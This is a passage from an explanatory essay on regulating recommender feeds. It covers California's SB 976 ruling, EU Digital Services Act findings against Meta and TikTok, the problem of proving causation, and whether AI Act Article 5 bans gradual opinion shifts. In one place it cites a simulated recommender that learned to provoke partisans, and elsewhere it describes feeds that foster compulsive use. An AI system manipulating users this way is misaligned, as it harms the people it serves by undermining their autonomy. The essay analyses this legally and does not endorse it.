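California has tried to regulate the feed itself through SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act. The law bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed", roughly one personalised using the user's past behaviour, unless a parent verifiably consents. It also limits a minor's default feed to one hour a day and, from 2027, requires companies to assess whether their users are minors.

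Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block key parts of the law, arguing that choosing what to show is a form of speech. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused because he thought they were unlikely to win. He wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests", as Stanciuc reports in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (2026). In his view, a company makes a value judgement when it bans videos about self-harm, but it isn't expressing a view about cats when it shows someone cat videos because a model predicts they will watch.

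The Supreme Court had left room for this distinction in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which treated a platform's moderation of content as protected expression but did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are protected too. Davila's ruling is not final, since he decided only whether to suspend the law while the case continues.

The mirror comparison seems to contradict Lanier directly, because a mirror does not change the face in front of it. It is a reasonable account of how the software makes predictions, but a much weaker one of what feeds do to people. The interests a feed reflects come partly from what earlier feeds showed, as when X's algorithm changed which accounts people followed. The company can also change what the feed shows by adjusting a ranking weight.

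Davila had to decide whether the feed expresses a message from the company, so he did not need to settle any of this. A feed can affect people without expressing anything. California's law rests on the assumption that personalised feeds change behaviour, since otherwise there would be little reason to restrict them.

The companies' position is also awkward. They often say a feed gives people what they want, as if it only reflected users' preferences. But to win protection as speakers, they have to stress their own judgement in choosing what people see, and making that case convincingly makes it harder to deny responsibility for the results.

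Mike Masnick, who edits Techdirt, rejects the distinction between design and speech. He imagines an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, but where every post is a video of paint drying. Nobody would become addicted, he argues, so the harm must come from what people post, and Section 230 protects platforms from liability for that. Eric Goldman, a law professor whom Masnick quotes, calls the line between design choices and decisions about publishing "illusory". Both worry that small websites will face the same lawsuits, since even showing a forum's newest posts first is a design choice.

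The paint example shows that addictive design needs interesting material, but the design could still make a difference once the material is there. If a platform keeps the same videos but turns off autoplay or holds notifications until morning, any change in use comes from the design. Goldman's point applies much more strongly to recommendation algorithms, because their purpose is to select which posts people see. That may explain why US remedies have mostly restricted hours and notifications rather than ranking.

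The free-speech objection is even stronger when a law targets changes in people's views. A two-hour limit applies whatever a teenager is reading, but a law against feeds that make people more conservative would restrict speech because it persuades, one of the weakest justifications a US government could offer in court. Legislators can avoid this problem with a neutral rule, such as a right to a feed without profiling, which would reduce any algorithmic influence on opinion without requiring officials to say which opinions are desirable.

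### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer users at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommenders use.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from building interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort their ability to make free and informed decisions. Typical examples are a cancel button that is hard to find and a pop-up that keeps returning until the user agrees. It is less clear whether a ranking formula can manipulate users in this sense.

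The European Commission's 2026 findings on Meta and TikTok rest mainly on Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, which require the largest platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including those from recommender systems, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The listed risks include harm to mental well-being and negative effects on public debate and elections. The law could therefore cover a slow change in political views, but the 2026 findings concern well-being.

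| Date | Company | Subject | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2026 | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations | Redesign of core features |
| 10 July 2026 | Meta | The same features on Instagram and Facebook | Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, effective breaks, a less engagement-oriented recommender |
| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | More weight on stated preferences, no use of viewing time, better controls, regular tests |

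All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If it confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion for Meta based on 2025 revenue. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Gizmodo's *EU says TikTok's addictive design likely violates the law*. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of the Meta findings as contestable.

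The European Commission's preliminary findings against Meta are about compulsive use. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) argues that constant new content shifts the brain into "autopilot mode" and that users can easily dismiss the apps' time-management tools. If that is right, people may scroll without quite deciding to, which is a kind of unnoticed behaviour. But this happens within an evening, unlike a slow change in how someone sees the world.

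### TikTok's rabbit holes

The November findings are closer to Lanier's concern because they address what the feed selects. The more a user watches one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends. The European Commission says in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that this can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

Investigators chose about 20,000 videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules and analysed them with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. Martin (2026) recounts in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials argued a video from a trend such as "what I eat in a day" may be harmless alone but damaging after hundreds of others like it. Like Lanier, they think that small exposures add up, but they apply the idea to mental health. They have not yet published enough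 to show how fast the harm grows or whether it levels off. They also keep their testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which is sensible but makes the evidence hard for outsiders to check.

TikTok acknowledges in its own risk report that what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm users even when every video complies with the rules, according to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026). TikTok responds with "dispersion" models meant to avoid showing a series of similar videos, but it does not say in the report how much repetition they allow. It supports its estimate of the remaining risk partly with figures on videos it removed for breaking the rules. Isola rightly objects that these figures do not cover videos that TikTok has no reason to remove.

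The most significant demand is that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose videos. Bot Mutiny reports in *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) that the Commission found pressing "not interested" may have little effect because the algorithm prioritises viewing time. If someone cannot look away from a video about dieting but then asks for fewer like it, the system gives more weight to the time spent watching than to the request. Relying on the request instead would let users act on a preference they have thought about, though it would not prevent every shift in their preferences.

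TikTok says the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresent how its platform works. The Commission has also proposed a KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

A confirmed breach of Articles 34 and 35 would not prove that a company had harmed a particular user or intended to, because the articles require companies to look for risks and reduce them. This is an advantage when dealing with slow changes that nobody has measured well, since the company has the data and must do the measuring.

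### Proving that a feed was the cause

A person who sues over a slight effect faces a statistical problem. Suppose that 100 teenagers in every 1,000 would develop a sleep disorder without a certain feed, and 120 develop one with it. If the feed never prevents the disorder, its share of the cases is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.12 − 0.10) / 0.12 ≈ 17%

Here p₁ is the risk with the feed and p₀ is the risk without it. Without other evidence, the odds are five to one that a particular teenager with the disorder would have had it anyway. The share of cases caused by the feed exceeds one half only when the feed more than doubles the risk. But among 100,000 teenagers, the same feed would cause 2,000 extra cases.

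The jury heard about K.G.M.'s own history, so her lawyers did not have to rely on averages alone. Under California law, the companies' conduct had to be a "substantial factor" in her harm, but it did not have to be the only cause. The verdict is therefore a judgement about one person and is weak evidence about the average user. Biedscheid, by contrast, was considering the whole state, so he could call Meta's platforms a "significant contributing factor" in a mental health crisis without deciding which children they had harmed.

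Changed views would be much harder to bring before a jury than compulsive use. A person who has become slightly more hostile to the opposing political party has no diagnosis, may not know that anything has happened, and would probably defend the new opinion as their own. If such changes show up only in statistics, as Lanier thinks, rules for whole platforms are a better way to deal with them than lawsuits by individuals.

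Companies may already have some of the missing evidence. According to Martin, an internal TikTok review showed that the company had made design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but had withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. If TikTok assigned people to that group at random, comparing them with other users would reveal a good deal about the effects of repeated exposure. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case shows why such experiments need outside oversight, although it cannot by itself establish that the changes would have saved him.

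### Whether the AI Act bans slow changes in opinion

Of the laws discussed here, the EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to prohibiting what Lanier describes. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which do not bind the courts, the ban applies only if every condition is met and a plausible causal link connects them.

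Suppose a feed ranks posts by predicted engagement and, over five years, makes its users slightly more hostile to the other political party. Nobody intended this, and few users have noticed. The feed is an AI system under the Act, because the Act's definition includes software that infers how to produce recommendations.

To fall under the ban, a system must use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. The guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly for people to perceive consciously. This is the law's standard example, though the experiments with hidden faces suggest that it has weak scientific support. A feed shows its posts openly. Users cannot see why those posts were selected, but that probably does not make the technique subliminal. Deception would require the feed to present false or misleading information, which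 an ordinary ranking formula does not do just by sorting posts.

Manipulation is the more promising category. It covers techniques that undermine people's autonomy, including some that people are aware of but cannot resist. The guidelines also consider systems that learn to manipulate during training without anyone intending it, so a learned change could qualify even though "purposefully" might seem to require a human plan, as Fogg's definition of persuasion does. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender, which learned to provoke partisans, is a fairly good example. A manipulative technique is much harder to identify if hostility is only a side effect of showing people what they are likely to answer.

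**Material distortion of behaviour.** The technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, so this step does not require intent. The distortion must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to make one they would not otherwise have made. The guidelines draw on EU consumer law here and separate manipulation from lawful persuasion. A court might well decide that a shift as small as the 0.12 standard deviations measured on X is not an appreciable impairment, because people whose feeds lean one way can still weigh up a decision.

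Gradual behaviour change also has no obvious moment of decision. A vote would be such a moment, and because the ban covers groups as well as individuals, a regulator could use an experiment to show that the feed had led thousands of people to vote differently. The regulator would still have to show that the feed had impaired their judgement and not merely informed or persuaded them.

**Significant harm.** The guidelines cover physical, psychological and financial harm, and consider its severity, scale, duration and reversibility. They also allow for cumulative effects, which is relevant to a change that takes years. But holding a different opinion is not an injury. A regulator could point to harassment, violence or severe distress, but would also have to prove that the hostility caused it. Treating the new opinion itself as the harm would require officials to decide which opinions people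 ought to have.

The imaginary feed would therefore probably fall outside the ban, mainly because the change is slight and the harm is unclear. Lanier's own description makes the ban harder to apply, since a change small enough for people to miss will usually be too small to count as a material distortion of their behaviour. Compulsive use that deprives a teenager of sleep and damages their health meets the harm condition much more easily, and a separate ban in Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age.

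The DSA is better suited to slow changes in opinion because it requires large platforms to assess their effects on public debate and elections even if no individual has suffered significant harm. The Commission could ask a platform to compare users with and without the engagement ranking over several years and to survey their views regularly. It would not have to accuse the company of manipulation to do so.
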